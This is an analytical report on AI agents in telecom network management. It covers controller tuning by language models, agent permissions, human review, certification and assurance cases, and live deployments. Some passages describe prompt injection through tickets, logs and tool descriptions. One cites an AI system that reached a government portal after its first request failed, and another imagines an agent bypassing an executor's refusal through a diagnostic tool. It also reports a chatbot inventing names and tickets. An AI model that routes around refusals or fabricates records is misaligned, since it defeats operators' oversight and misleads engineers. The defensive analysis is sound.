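The gain, K, sets how strongly the controller reacts. The calculation takes about a microsecond, and the network takes 5 milliseconds to show the effect. The language model never sets the share. Software asks it for a new gain when the controller needs more than two corrections, on average, to reach a target. The model receives up to ten earlier gains with their results, along with instructions to keep moving the gain in the same direction if that has helped and to reverse if it hasn't. Meanwhile, the controller keeps using the old gain, so a slow answer doesn't interrupt it.

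In one run, the model raised the gain from 0.3 to 0.7. When the radio signal got worse, it raised the gain to 1.1 and then 1.5. The controller then reached every target in a single correction.

The researchers tested the design on a 5G network with one cell, using signal measurements from 78 vehicle journeys. The cell's capacity fell from 120 to 30 megabits per second (Mbps) where coverage was poor. The target was a steady 20 Mbps, give or take 5. The error in the table is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

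| Method | Error (Mbps) | Corrections needed | Time for the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4 | 1.5 | 82 ms |
| Controller with GPT-4o | 4.5 | 1.6 | About 450 ms |
| Controller tuned by hand | 4.5 | 2.0 | None |
| Controller with Llama 3.2 1B | 11.8 | 59.5 | 69 ms |
| Controller, badly tuned | 12.0 | 61.0 | None |
| GPT-4o alone | 12.8 | 1.8 | About 450 ms |
| Controller with Gemma 2 2B | 21.7 | 45.6 | 98 ms |
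| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48.0 | 3.4 | 135 ms |

The best combinations only matched a well-tuned controller, so their advantage is that no engineer has to do the tuning. The paper's headline fivefold reduction in error depends on the model, and was about threefold for GPT-4o and tenfold for Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 2 2B, the controller did worse than with a bad gain and no model.

### What the controller guarantees

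Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein argue that the controller supplies guarantees that a language model can't. A simplified calculation shows how far they reach. If the data rate is proportional to the share of capacity, with g Mbps for each percentage point, then after each correction

new error = (1 − gK) × old error

The error shrinks only if the gain K is between 0 and 2/g. At full capacity the cell carries 120 Mbps, so g is 1.2 and K must stay below about 1.67. With a gain of 0.75, an error of 8 Mbps falls to 0.8 Mbps after one correction. With a gain of 2, the same error becomes −11.2 Mbps after one correction and 15.7 Mbps after two, and the data rate keeps swinging further from the target until the share hits 0 or 100%.

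The controller is stable with a suitable gain, but the model's instructions let it choose any positive gain, so the two together are not guaranteed to be stable. A gain of 3 would work well in poor coverage, where g is 0.3, but would make the controller unstable when the signal recovered. An operator could prevent this with one line of ordinary code that rejects gains above the limit for the best signal. The gains in the run described above stayed below that limit. The researchers plan to add checkers that validate every numerical action.

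The limit of 0 to 100% covers the whole system because it applies to the final output, whatever the model chooses. A narrower range could protect other users of the cell in the same way. But no limit on the controller helps if the model misreads the request. For example, if an operator asks for 20 Mbps and the model passes on 2 Mbps, the controller will deliver 2 Mbps.

### Identity and permissions

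An executor can enforce an agent's limits only if it knows which agent is making the request. NGMN wants every agent to have an identity it can prove, a narrow role, and least privilege, meaning only the access its job requires. For example, an energy-saving agent might be allowed to switch off spare capacity at 400 named base stations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. but have no access to routers.

NGMN's project leaders told Fierce Network that without agent identities, unapproved and untraceable agents could operate outside the operator's rules, and investigators couldn't tell which agent had caused an incident. They also said NGMN doesn't know how widely operators already use these identities.

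NGMN wants an agent's identity to stay the same throughout its life, so that its record stays with it. But if a supplier replaces the language model, the new model would be trusted on the basis of the old one's record. The identity should therefore include the exact model version, and permissions that depend on the record should lapse when the version changes.

Agents can also advertise their role, skills and conditions of use in an "agent card", which NGMN expects other agents to use when they look for help. Bilal and colleagues note that a card can document an agent's limits but not enforce them. Delegation is a particular weak point. If the energy-saving agent asks a routing agent to make a change on its behalf, the executor receives a request from an agent with permission to change routers, so it must also check the permissions of the agent that started the task.

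### Agents that tune the same cells

Two agents can stay within their permissions and still work against each other. For example, suppose two neighbouring cells, A and B, have equal capacity, with A at 18% load and B at 55%. An energy-saving agent switches off any cell below 20%, so it switches off A. A's users move to B, which rises to 73%. A second agent, which prevents overload, switches a neighbour back on whenever a cell exceeds 70%, so it switches A back on. The loads return to 18% and 55% and the cycle repeats, with each switch potentially interrupting calls.

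A register that gives each setting one owner at a time would catch two agents writing different values to the same setting. It would also catch one agent switching a cell off while another switches it on, provided the register treats both actions as changes to one setting. It would miss agents that change different settings with the same effect, such as transmission power and the threshold for moving to another cell. Testing the agents together on a digital twin could reveal such conflicts. Once the agents are in service, software can freeze a setting that has changed back and forth, say, three times in an hour.

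The simplest way to settle a conflict between agents is to fix a rule in advance. In this case, the rule could let the energy-saving agent switch off a cell only if neighbouring cells would stay below 70%. For conflicts nobody has foreseen, NGMN envisages a supervisory agent that coordinates the specialist agents and resolves their disagreements. If the supervisor is also a language model, it can make mistakes too, so fixed rules should still protect essential services.

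Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein let agents negotiate. In their tests, companies that share a radio network each have an agent that argues for a data rate, and the network owner's agent mediates. An optimiser first calculates a fair range. It lowers each company's score by the square of the distance between the rate it gets and the rate it asked for:

score = −α × (rate received − rate requested)²

Here α measures how much the company minds a difference. The optimiser also penalises both disagreement and distance from the network owner's preferred rate. It repeats the calculation 100 times with slightly different requests and gives the agents a 95% confidence interval for the average result.

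With the interval, GPT-4o's average error fell from 9.0 to 0.6 Mbps, and all six models tested stayed at or below 1.3 Mbps. A well-tuned optimiser alone had an error of 0.9 Mbps, so the language models mostly add the ability to discuss and explain the result. The interval is an instruction in the model's input rather than a hard limit, and an agent may go outside it if it gives a reason. It also measures only how much the calculation varies, so extra runs make it narrower without adding information about what the companies need. Because the result lies near the average request, a company can gain by exaggerating. With three companies of equal weight, one that asks for 100 Mbps instead of 70 raises the average by 10 Mbps.

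In a demonstration on one vehicle journey, the full system used 44% less radio capacity than a fixed target of 55 Mbps would have. Part of the saving came from providing less service. When coverage worsened, the agents settled on 13 Mbps, and later they agreed to switch the radio network off until the signal improved. On a public network, agents must not be allowed to negotiate over the capacity for emergency calls.

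### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer can catch mistakes that software has no specification for. An engineer may know that a clinic is moving next week, or that "keep the hospital's traffic separate" has a specific meaning in that customer's contract. Reviewers are less likely to notice that a harmless-looking deletion on one router will overload another. At Rogers, the audits in the change process did not flag the removal of the filter.

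Bilal and colleagues recommend showing reviewers a fixed bundle instead of the agent's conversation. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions it assumes, completed checks, the plan for the first deployment, the rollback steps, and links to the evidence. If such a bundle had shown Rogers' staff how many routes would enter OSPF before and after the deletion, the jump would have been hard to overlook. But Bilal and colleagues caution that a review can still be poor even when the bundle is good.

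Reviewing every change becomes harder as the number of changes grows. At five minutes per review, 27 changes a day take a little over two hours. An agent that makes 100,000 changes a year, or about 274 a day, would need about 23 hours of review a day, and reviewers would probably spend less time on each change.

Habit may be harder to deal with, because it gets worse as the agent improves. If 10,000 proposals reach the reviewer each year and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful one about every five weeks and approves roughly a thousand good ones in between. A reviewer who catches nine of the year's ten harmful proposals lets one through, which just meets the example operator's target, but one who has come to expect good proposals and catches only half lets five through.

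The operator can measure this by adding a harmful proposal to the queue every week, marked so that the executor will never apply it. A reviewer who catches all 52 in a year probably misses fewer than 6% of harmful proposals, at least those like the planted ones. The operator can also reserve human review for changes that could do serious harm, which leaves reviewers more time for each. The risk rating then becomes critical, because a dangerous change wrongly rated as low-risk would skip human review, just as a wrong rating removed the extra scrutiny at Rogers.

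### Text and measurements that mislead the agent

An agent reads text that its operator didn't write. Customers describe faults in tickets, equipment copies outside data into logs, and suppliers write the descriptions of the model's tools. Any of these can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, whether or not someone planted it. Ericsson's warning that no known technique reliably prevents this applies to all three sources.

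Bilal and colleagues propose labeling information by how far the agent may rely on it. Written policies and verified network maps are authoritative, manuals and tickets are advisory, and chat logs and text from outside are untrusted. The labels help the surrounding software decide which information may justify a change. But a ticket may combine an engineer's notes with a customer's message, so each passage needs its own label. An authoritative source can also be out of date.

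Bilal and colleagues recommend giving agents tools with fixed input formats, version numbers and narrow access instead of a general command line. The operator can then review a tool's description once and block the tool if the description changes. The review doesn't show that the tool works as described, so the operator also has to test its behaviour.

A model can reason correctly from false measurements and still reach the wrong conclusion. The usual defence is to compare sources. If a router reports that a link is down, its neighbour's counters should agree. But if both reports pass through the same collection system, a fault or an intruder there can alter both.

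Least privilege and the executor limit the damage when these defences fail, because they stop a misled agent from making changes outside its role. The agent can still do harm within its role. For example, an energy-saving agent that believes a false report of low traffic could use its permissions to switch off busy cells. A cap on how many cells it may switch off in an hour would limit the harm even if nobody had detected the false report.

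Bilal and colleagues also want agents to refuse to act when the evidence is too weak. This prevents some harmful changes, but bad data can then stop a necessary repair, and outages tend to produce bad data. At Rogers, engineers could not access the logs when they most needed them. An operator that relies on agents for repairs therefore has to keep enough engineers who can do the work without the agents.

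## What have agents done in live networks so far?

In the best-documented live deployments, agents read telemetry, look for faults and give advice, while engineers or older rule-based software make the changes. There is therefore a fair amount of evidence about how useful agents are as assistants, but very little about how often they would break a working service if they could change it.

### Two weeks on an exhibition network

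Every year, engineers build a network called ShowNet for Interop Tokyo, an exhibition of network technology, and take it down when the exhibition closes. ShowNet is partly a demonstration, but exhibitors and visitors also rely on it for internet access. In 2025 it had about 700 devices, with routers and switches from eight vendors. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) reports on the use of a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 by 105 ShowNet engineers from 31 May to 13 June. They were 27 of the experts who designed and ran the network, 41 students and junior staff, and 37 vendor specialists.

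The chatbot could search the network's design documents, read trouble tickets, and log in to devices to run commands. It had no list of valid commands, so it wrote commands from what it had learned in training. The researchers switched off its ability to change configurations so that a mistake couldn't disrupt the exhibition.

The model ran 1,427 commands on devices from four vendors: Cisco, Juniper, Huawei and A10 Networks. Of these, 85.1% ran and the other 213 failed because of syntax errors. Manuals for these vendors' equipment are public and were probably in the model's training data, so a smaller share of commands might run on less familiar equipment.

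A router can accept a command that doesn't do what the engineer asked. One engineer asked a model to find any links on the core routers that used the IS-IS protocol but weren't set to a maximum packet size of 9,000 bytes. This requires listing the links that use IS-IS and then checking the maximum packet size on each, but the model tried to do both with one command. The Cisco routers rejected their version of the command, while the Juniper routers accepted theirs but returned no clear result. If an agent had write access, accepted commands like this would be a bigger worry than rejected ones, because a rejected command normally leaves the router unchanged.

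The chatbot also made mistakes about equipment. When asked for a basic Cisco 8000 router configuration, it wrote one for the wrong operating system, with commands in the wrong format. It often wrote faulty configurations for devices whose manuals aren't public.

The chatbot made up some of its answers. When an engineer asked for team members' names, which weren't in any document the chatbot could search, it invented them. It also listed nonexistent tickets as assigned to an organisation. The invented tickets are more troubling because the chatbot had a tool for reading the real ones, and Nakamura and Eguchi couldn't find out why it had gone wrong.

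### How much the ratings can tell us

Engineers had the option of marking each response as helpful or faulty. They rated 389 of 4,007 responses (9.7%), and 265 of those ratings were positive. The resulting positive rate of 68.1% is the study's main result.

The engineers chose which 389 responses to rate, so the margin of error for a random sample, about 5 percentage points, doesn't apply. The estimated share of all responses that were helpful depends heavily on how they chose. It is about 52% if they were twice as likely to rate a helpful response as a faulty one, and about 81% if they were twice as likely to rate a faulty one. The ratings alone are consistent with any share from 6.6% to 96.9%, although neither extreme is plausible.

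The experts who ran the network also rated a larger share of the responses they received (19%) than the vendors' specialists did (6%). This difference matters little, because weighting each group by the number of responses it received gives about 67%. The larger uncertainty is why engineers rated some responses and not others.

A rating also reflects what the engineer believed at the time. Junior engineers gave 60% of the ratings and often asked about technology they were still learning, so they may have rated some confident but wrong answers positively.

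Nakamura and Eguchi note that 68.1% is close to the roughly 70% that language models scored on coding and tool-calling benchmarks, and they take this as a sign that the result fits a broader trend. But the similarity is weak evidence, because those benchmarks score the answer to every task, while the engineers judged only the responses they chose to.

Comparisons within the study are somewhat more useful, provided engineers chose what to rate in much the same way throughout. Engineers gave positive ratings to 77.0% of the 61 responses they rated on checking the state of the network, and to 58.7% of the 46 on troubleshooting. The difference is about two standard errors, so it could be chance, but it agrees with the laboratory tests, in which agents noticed faults much more often than they found the causes. Responses in conversations that used both documents and live device data were rated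 positively more often (79.1%) than those in conversations that used documents alone (61.4%).

The vendors' specialists were the least satisfied, with a positive rate of 43.8%, against about 70% for the other two groups. They had received slides instead of a briefing and often asked for things the chatbot couldn't do. For example, when one asked it to check whether an address was reachable, the chatbot sent a test message from a router, and the test failed because of a routing problem.

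GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, and Nakamura and Eguchi expect reasoning to improve how a model handles device commands. A current model might well manage the two-step query about packet sizes. Nakamura and Eguchi's figure of 68.1% is best read as a rough estimate for one model from 2025.

### How cloud companies use language models

Three large internet companies have used language models in their own networks for longer, but they keep the models within fixed procedures.

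Alibaba Cloud's monitoring detects about 2,600 anomalies in a typical week. Older rules written by engineers repair 2,377 of them without a person or a language model, and on-call operators handle the other 202. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, a language-model system that advises the operators on these. BiAn takes alerts from 11 monitoring tools about six suspect devices and compares the devices' symptoms. If the cause is still unclear, it also considers how the devices connect and which one raised an alarm first. It then ranks the devices by how likely each is to have caused the incident and explains the ranking. An operator decides what to do next, such as isolating a router.

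ByteDance limits the model further. *NetAssistant* (Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the company's data centre networks. It began in 2020 without a large language model, and the team later added one to interpret questions. The model matches each question to one of more than 100 kinds of request, and ordinary software then runs the corresponding workflow, a series of checks that network engineers have written and tested. If someone asks about "Santa Clara" and the company has two sites there, the chatbot asks which one they mean.

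Most of these workflows only read data, but a workflow can include an action, such as pausing a service on a switch to see whether it is causing an overload. Some workflows are open only to certain staff, and the team thinks a person should confirm dangerous operations. Engineers write the workflows because the team found that language models were poor at learning diagnostic logic and at processing live monitoring data. That finding was based on models from 2023, and BiAn suggests it was out of date by 2025, at least for data that other software has filtered first.

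Meta's teams build their own agents on a framework called Confucius. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had been running for two years and had more than 60 applications. Confucius represents each job as a directed acyclic graph, a chart of steps in which no path leads back to an earlier step, and connects the agents to Meta's existing management tools and validation methods. The abstract mentions ways for people and models to interact, but doesn't list which actions an agent may take alone or which a person must approve. The number of applications shows that Meta's engineers find the framework worth using, but it doesn't measure how often the agents are right.

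In an early version of Alibaba's BiAn, the agents planned their own analysis. They repeated the same actions, failed to stop, or collected so much text that their performance fell. The team then gave each agent a narrow role in a fixed sequence. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba acknowledge that this makes the system less flexible, since it can't skip an irrelevant step or retry a failed one. The agents' failure to stop in practice supports the budgets and stop rules that Bilal and colleagues propose.

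### Time saved and faults missed

To measure BiAn's effect during its first ten months in service, Alibaba had two operators of similar skill investigate the same incident in parallel, one by hand and the other with BiAn. Those using BiAn took 20.5% less time on average to find the cause, and 55.2% less in high-risk incidents. This is better evidence than a comparison of one year with the next, when the network and its faults may have changed. However, individual operators differ, and someone in a shadow role doesn't carry the same responsibility as the operator on call.

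The saving applies only to the investigation. Once operators know the cause, they need about two more minutes to start the repair. If an investigation would have taken 10 minutes, a 20.5% saving shortens the total from 12 minutes to about 10.

The researchers also tested BiAn on 357 past incidents. It ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of them and among its top three in 99.3%. An older tool that picks the device with the most alerts was right in 86.3%. BiAn was least accurate in high-risk incidents, where it saves the most time. Its accuracy there fell below 90%, which is a good reason to keep an operator in charge of those incidents.

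At 202 incidents a week, an error rate of 4.5% would mean choosing the wrong device about nine times a week. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba say that applying a repair to the wrong device is tolerable in most cases. This may be true in a data centre with plenty of spare routers, but if only one router still connects a hospital to the emergency exchange, isolating it would be a serious error.

The true error rate may also be higher than 4.5%. At the usual weekly rate, Alibaba would have had about 15,000 incidents in the 17 months the test covers, so the researchers used only about 2% of them. They chose non-trivial cases in which operators had later agreed on the faulty device, which leaves out incidents that nobody could explain. BiAn assumes that each incident has a single faulty device. It doesn't yet handle incidents caused by links, and it can't find faults that trigger no alerts. The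 list of six suspects it receives leaves out the faulty device 1% to 2% of the time.

ByteDance evaluated NetAssistant mainly by how much work it saved engineers. The company estimated that in July and August 2023, the chatbot prevented 50% to 90% of each day's requests for help. It counted a request as prevented if someone used the chatbot and then didn't contact an engineer. That count includes people who gave up and people who would never have asked an engineer. For example, if 60 people stop at the chatbot and 40 contact an engineer, the company's measure is 60%. If half of the 60 would never have contacted an engineer, the chatbot prevented 30 of 70 requests, or 43%.

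When people did contact an engineer, the work usually took 20% to 25% less time if they brought the chatbot's diagnosis. But they chose whether to use it, so the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways.

About 10% of the network problems that the chatbot NetAssistant reported were false alarms. Wang and colleagues at ByteDance calculated that it missed no network problems in four of the six months they studied and at most 1.25% in the others. These figures cover only incidents that users noticed, so they leave out any fault that both users and the chatbot missed. The team considers missed faults much more harmful than false alarms, because a wrong "healthy" answer can lead engineers to look for the cause in the wrong place.

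Two of the team's cases show that errors can come from outside the model. In one, a switch failed at night, but the alarm that it was unreachable arrived two hours late because the monitoring system tested only the switch's management port, which was still working. NetAssistant inferred the failure from other evidence, and the engineers corrected the monitoring. The other case shows that an assistant that gives everyone the official explanation will also spread a wrong one. A user asked why a service was slow, and the chatbot repeated the network team's first conclusion, that a recent configuration change was the cause. The real cause was an older mistake on a different device.

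### An agent that changes a mobile network

Deutsche Telekom describes a system with more authority, RAN Guardian, which has been live since November 2025 and prepares the mobile network for concerts, festivals and other events. According to the company, it is built on Google's Gemini 2.5 and consists of several agents. One searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors the load in real time, and recommends measures. A third carries them out, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

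The company says work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes. It also claims to be the first network operator to rely on a "highly developed" AI agent in network management, which is hard to check because the phrase has no fixed meaning. In its announcement, the company doesn't say how many changes the agent has made, how many went wrong, how often engineers had to reverse one, or which changes need a person's approval. It describes the agent in different places as assisting staff, recommending measures and acting autonomously.

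Preparing for events seems a reasonable first job for an agent. Engineers know the date and place in advance, and a poor change to a few cells should do much less harm than the filter deletion that brought down the Rogers core. But the time saved doesn't show whether people at a festival could make calls. Deutsche Telekom would have to compare dropped and blocked calls at similar events with and without the agent to find out.

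The agent's use of social media is also a risk, because someone could advertise a concert that doesn't exist and the agent might move capacity to an empty field. Deutsche Telekom says the agent verifies the information it collects, but doesn't explain how. Measuring the real load before moving capacity would stop most of these mistakes, and a cap on how much the agent may take from neighbouring cells would limit the harm from the rest.

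### What people still decide

| System | What it does without approval | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| ShowNet chatbot | Searches documents, reads tickets, runs commands that don't change settings | Every configuration change |
| BiAn | Ranks suspect devices and explains why | What to do about them |
| NetAssistant | Chooses and runs workflows | What the workflows contain, and whether to go ahead with dangerous operations |
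| Confucius | Not given in the paper's abstract | Not given in the paper's abstract |
| RAN Guardian | By the company's account, adjusts radio capacity and settings | Not given in the company's announcement |

RAN Guardian seems to be ahead of what most telecom operators do. *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, roughly agrees with TM Forum that most networks are at Level 2 or 3, and adds that automation there mainly follows written policies and reacts to events. According to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, the agents that operators now deploy analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions. Letting them make and carry out decisions alone is a longer-term ambition.

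The teams had different reasons for caution. The ShowNet researchers wanted to protect a service that people were using. The ByteDance team feared that a misunderstood question could cause "immeasurable losses". The Alibaba team wanted operators to be able to follow the system's reasoning. It also worried that random variation in a model's output would disrupt operators' decisions, so it reduced the variation by running the final analysis three times and averaging the rankings.

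Telecom executives have recently talked more about security. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, warned that agents and software from other companies could create risks that spread beyond one operator's network. T-Mobile US is spending more on monitoring and responding to AI. Terje Jensen, a security officer at Telenor, told TelecomTV that his company tests advanced models on its own software and has found a number of vulnerabilities this way, not all of them critical. Telenor also wants suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a fix is ready, and it is reviewing its recovery plans. These measures would help protect a network from attackers who use AI, but they don't determine which changes an operator's own agent may make.

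### Incidents and who gets the blame

TelecomTV also mentions an incident outside telecoms, in which an AI system gained access to an Australian government portal after its first request had failed. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a network. For example, if the executor, the program that holds the passwords and carries out approved changes, refused an agent's request to edit a router, the agent could find a diagnostic tool that can send the same command and use that instead. The refusal protects the router only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An operator can test this on a digital twin by refusing a reasonable request and recording what the agent tries next.

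Such incidents may be hard to recognise in outage reports. If a ShowNet engineer had copied one of the chatbot's faulty configurations onto a router and cut off a hall, the report could truthfully have blamed human error, since a person entered the commands. The chatbot's part would appear only if the engineer mentioned it or someone compared the commands with the chat log. A report could also overstate an agent's part. If an engineer gives an agent permission to delete things it never needs to delete, and it deletes the wrong one, the operator can blame either the agent or the permission. Investigators should record both, because replacing the language model won't correct the permission.

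Even if the ShowNet chatbot and BiAn never contributed to an outage, that would be almost no evidence of how often agents with write access cause outages.

### The counts that are missing

An operator deciding whether to give an agent write access would learn most from RAN Guardian, but it would need to know how many changes the agent has made. At ten changes a day from November 2025 to early October 2026, the agent would have made about 3,300. If none caused a serious error, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,100 on the rate of serious errors. At ten changes a month, the total would be about 110, and the upper limit would be almost 3%. Deutsche Telekom's announcement gives neither the number of changes nor the number of errors, so outsiders can't calculate a limit.

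Near misses are as important as outages. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, 20 of which would break a service, and engineers stop 19 of them, so customers notice one outage. If the operator takes this as evidence that the agent is reliable and removes the approval step, the next 1,000 changes may cause 20 outages, even if the agent is no worse than before, because the earlier record reflected the engineers' work as well as the agent's.

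Outsiders also can't repeat the companies' tests. Wang and colleagues, who built the NIKA benchmark, note that NetAssistant, BiAn and Confucius have no public test data and that their developers disclosed little about the networks involved. They say it is unclear whether BiAn's design would work as well on other kinds of network. Employees of the companies helped write all three papers. A company that abandoned an agent after a bad trial would have less reason to publish a paper about it.

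## How could an operator prove to others that an agent is trustworthy?

Operators have the counts that outsiders lack, but most seem unable to turn them into evidence. In a survey of 130 operators by TM Forum and IBM's Institute for Business Value, 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence of it (TM Forum, 2026).

### What the survey measured

The survey had 130 respondents who make decisions about AI at operators, so 14% is about 18 people. If they were a random sample, the true figures would probably lie between 64% and 80% for belief and between 8% and 20% for evidence, so chance can't explain the gap.

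The exact question is less clear. TM Forum's June announcement refers to providers who believe their AI is trustworthy, while a July announcement (TM Forum, 2026) refers to leaders who are confident in the AI they are putting into production. Developing Telecoms, reporting on the conference where TM Forum presented the result, gave the lower figure as 18% and attributed both figures to "enterprises". Someone may have confused 18 respondents with 18%, but that is a guess.

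None of these versions is limited to network agents, so the answers may also cover customer service chatbots. The announcements also don't define evidence, so one manager might count a written policy while another might count only a measured error rate. An operator without evidence could still have a reliable agent but couldn't prove it to a hospital that depends on the network.

Both sponsors gain if operators worry about the gap, since TM Forum is developing certifications and IBM sells AI software and consulting. But the respondents had little reason to understate their own evidence, which makes the low figure easier to believe. TM Forum's *Trust and assurance the key to scaling AI deployments*, which introduces the full report, says the researchers also interviewed AI leaders at operators about the evidence they produce. TelecomTV's *Governance and assurance key to telco sovereign AI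 success* describes separate TM Forum research in which 43% of operators were already investing in the governance and auditing they would need to offer AI under national control.

### A certificate for governance

In October 2026, TM Forum announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with the consultancy Accenture. ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding telecom operators support it. Days earlier, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reported that TM Forum was urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions.

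The scheme sets trust levels and a process for certifying AI systems, according to TelecomTV. Its requirements cover policy, people, process and platform controls. For a network agent, the policy might state which changes need approval, and the people would include a named owner. A process would cover what happens after a failed test, and platform controls would include the executor that applies approved changes. Operators must show how they have implemented these controls and how well the controls work.

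Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that many operators have policies but can't measure whether they follow them. He wants them to monitor performance, detect drift, manage where their data comes from and set clear thresholds for acceptable behaviour. TelecomTV doesn't say how many trust levels TM Forum's certification scheme has or what an operator must do to reach each one. The scheme may be unfinished, because Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes a multi-year agreement that "will result in" a certification.

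Some of the controls are easy enough to build. At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas the same month, 40 teams worked on them in a simulated telecom environment. The winning entry, from Infosys, stopped operations that broke preset limits and passed the decision to a person. It also tracked spending and performance drift.

### Does it certify the agent or the operator?

The scheme's four headings mostly concern the organisation around the agent, although TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* (2026) announced it as a "benchmark for autonomous network agents". An operator could therefore meet them, like NGMN's requirements, with an agent that often picks the wrong repair.

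The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the auditor Schellman certified the management system for IBM's Granite language models. The certificate covers how IBM manages the models, so a customer can't use it to determine how often Granite is right.

Good procedures also don't guarantee good decisions. At Rogers, the filter deletion counted as low-risk under the procedure, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure might have found nothing wrong that morning.

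Test results go out of date, and only good governance keeps them current. An agent that scored well in March may do badly in June on new routers, and nobody would learn this from the March laboratory report. A certification scheme that requires thresholds and measurements also gives assessors some view of the agent's behaviour. These are good reasons to want a certificate, but its value depends on who sets the thresholds. An operator that makes 10,000 changes a year and allows itself one serious error in 100 can meet its own threshold and still break a working service 100 times a year. A customer should therefore ask for the thresholds and the counts behind the certificate.

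Other schemes test the product. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI, the British standards body, announced an assessment of finished language-model applications in October. The assessment covers the effects of a company's own data, instructions and guardrails as well as the model, and can measure how often answers are correct and consistent with the facts. It is aimed at applications such as chatbots and summarising tools, so an agent that adjusts base stations would need tests of how its actions affect the network.

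### An assurance case for one permission

An operator can connect governance to an agent's behaviour with an assurance case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The case is easier to write and to challenge if it covers a single permission, such as adjusting antenna tilt.

Tilt is the angle at which a base station's antenna points below the horizontal, and on many antennas software can change it remotely. On flat ground, the centre of the beam from an antenna at height h reaches the ground at a distance of

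d = h / tan(tilt)

The centre of the beam from an antenna 30 metres up reaches level ground 429 metres away at a tilt of 4 degrees and 343 metres away at 5 degrees. The signal carries beyond that point but gets weaker. A steeper tilt reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too steep a tilt can leave people at the edge of the cell without a signal.

Suppose an operator wants to let an agent set the antenna tilt on 400 named base stations without approval. The agent must keep the tilt between 3 and 7 degrees, move an antenna by at most 1 degree at a time, and make no more than ten changes a day. The operator claims that fewer than 1 change in 1,000 will leave people without a signal where they had one before, and that the executor will undo any such change within 15 minutes.

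| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed its limits | Engineers inspect the executor's code and send it requests just inside and just outside each limit | The agent can reach the antennas through another tool, or an antenna reads the executor's numbers in different units |
| Changes within the limits rarely remove coverage | 3,000 varied trials on a digital twin with no loss of coverage, and measurements on real streets | The twin's map lacks a new building, or a neighbouring station is out of service |
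| The executor notices lost coverage and restores the old tilt in time | Drills in which engineers set a bad tilt on purpose, with test phones at the edge of the cell | The monitoring relies on reports from phones that no longer have a signal |
| The tests match the system in service | Records of the exact agent, antennas and base stations in the tests | Someone replaces the model or the antennas |

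The third sub-claim is easy to get wrong because a phone without a signal can't report the problem or start a call that might later drop. The dropped-call rate could even improve after a bad change, because the figures no longer include the people with the worst reception. The monitoring therefore needs test phones, or an alarm when fewer phones than usual connect from the edge of the cell.

The operator can also work out which sub-claim matters most. Suppose it has a million customers, the agent makes 2,000 tilt changes a year, and each loss of coverage affects 100 people for 15 minutes. At the claimed rate, there would be two losses a year, and customers would lose 3,000 minutes of service in total (2 × 100 × 15). The operator earlier allowed 2.6 minutes a year for each customer, which adds up to 2.6 million minutes.

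If the automatic undo fails and each loss lasts eight hours, customers lose a total of 96,000 minutes, still under 4% of the allowance. But if a bug lets the agent tilt all 400 antennas too far at once, and it takes two hours to fix, they lose 4.8 million minutes. The evidence about the limits therefore deserves the most scrutiny. Engineers can also make this evidence the strongest, because the executor is ordinary code.

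These totals would not help someone who needs an ambulance during those 15 minutes. In many countries, a phone can make an emergency call over another company's network when its own has no signal. The operator could add this as a sub-claim, but would have to show that another network covers the same streets.

An operator that writes its own case will tend to collect evidence in its favour, so someone else should look for ways the case could be wrong. The case should list any that they couldn't rule out. Suppose these reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the digital twin's coverage map is badly wrong. More trials on the same map won't reduce that doubt, but measurements on real streets might.

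### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

The assurance case covers what the agent should do in general, but after an outage, a regulator will also want to know what the agent did that day and why. Lupo warns that an operator must be able to reconstruct the agent's decision, and that having logs isn't enough.

Suppose calls fail on one street after the agent changes an antenna's tilt from 4 to 5 degrees. An ordinary log might contain only the time, the antenna and the two values. A fuller record could show that the agent acted on a six-hour-old report of interference without requesting a newer one. The operator could then configure the executor to reject old measurements, which is likely to help more than replacing the model.

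| What to keep | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, its settings and the software around it | Which system made the decision |
| The full standing instructions and the request | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Copies of all the data the agent read, with the time of each measurement | Whether its information was wrong or old |
| Every tool call and reply, in order | What it checked and what it skipped |
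| The permissions and approvals in force at that moment | Whether it was allowed to act |
| The change that the executor applied and the settings it read back | What happened to the network |

The record needs copies of the data because monitoring systems often delete or summarise old measurements. Storage is rarely an obstacle. If an agent makes 10,000 changes a year in 20 steps each, with 5 kilobytes of text per step, the year's record takes up about a gigabyte. Privacy can be harder, since trouble tickets may contain customers' names and phone numbers. The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, which may be too short because the removal of a backup route can go unnoticed until the main one fails.

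Outsiders also need a reason to believe that nobody edited the record afterwards. The executor should write it, so that the agent can't alter it. The executor can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that it computes from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintᵢ = H(entryᵢ, fingerprintᵢ₋₁)

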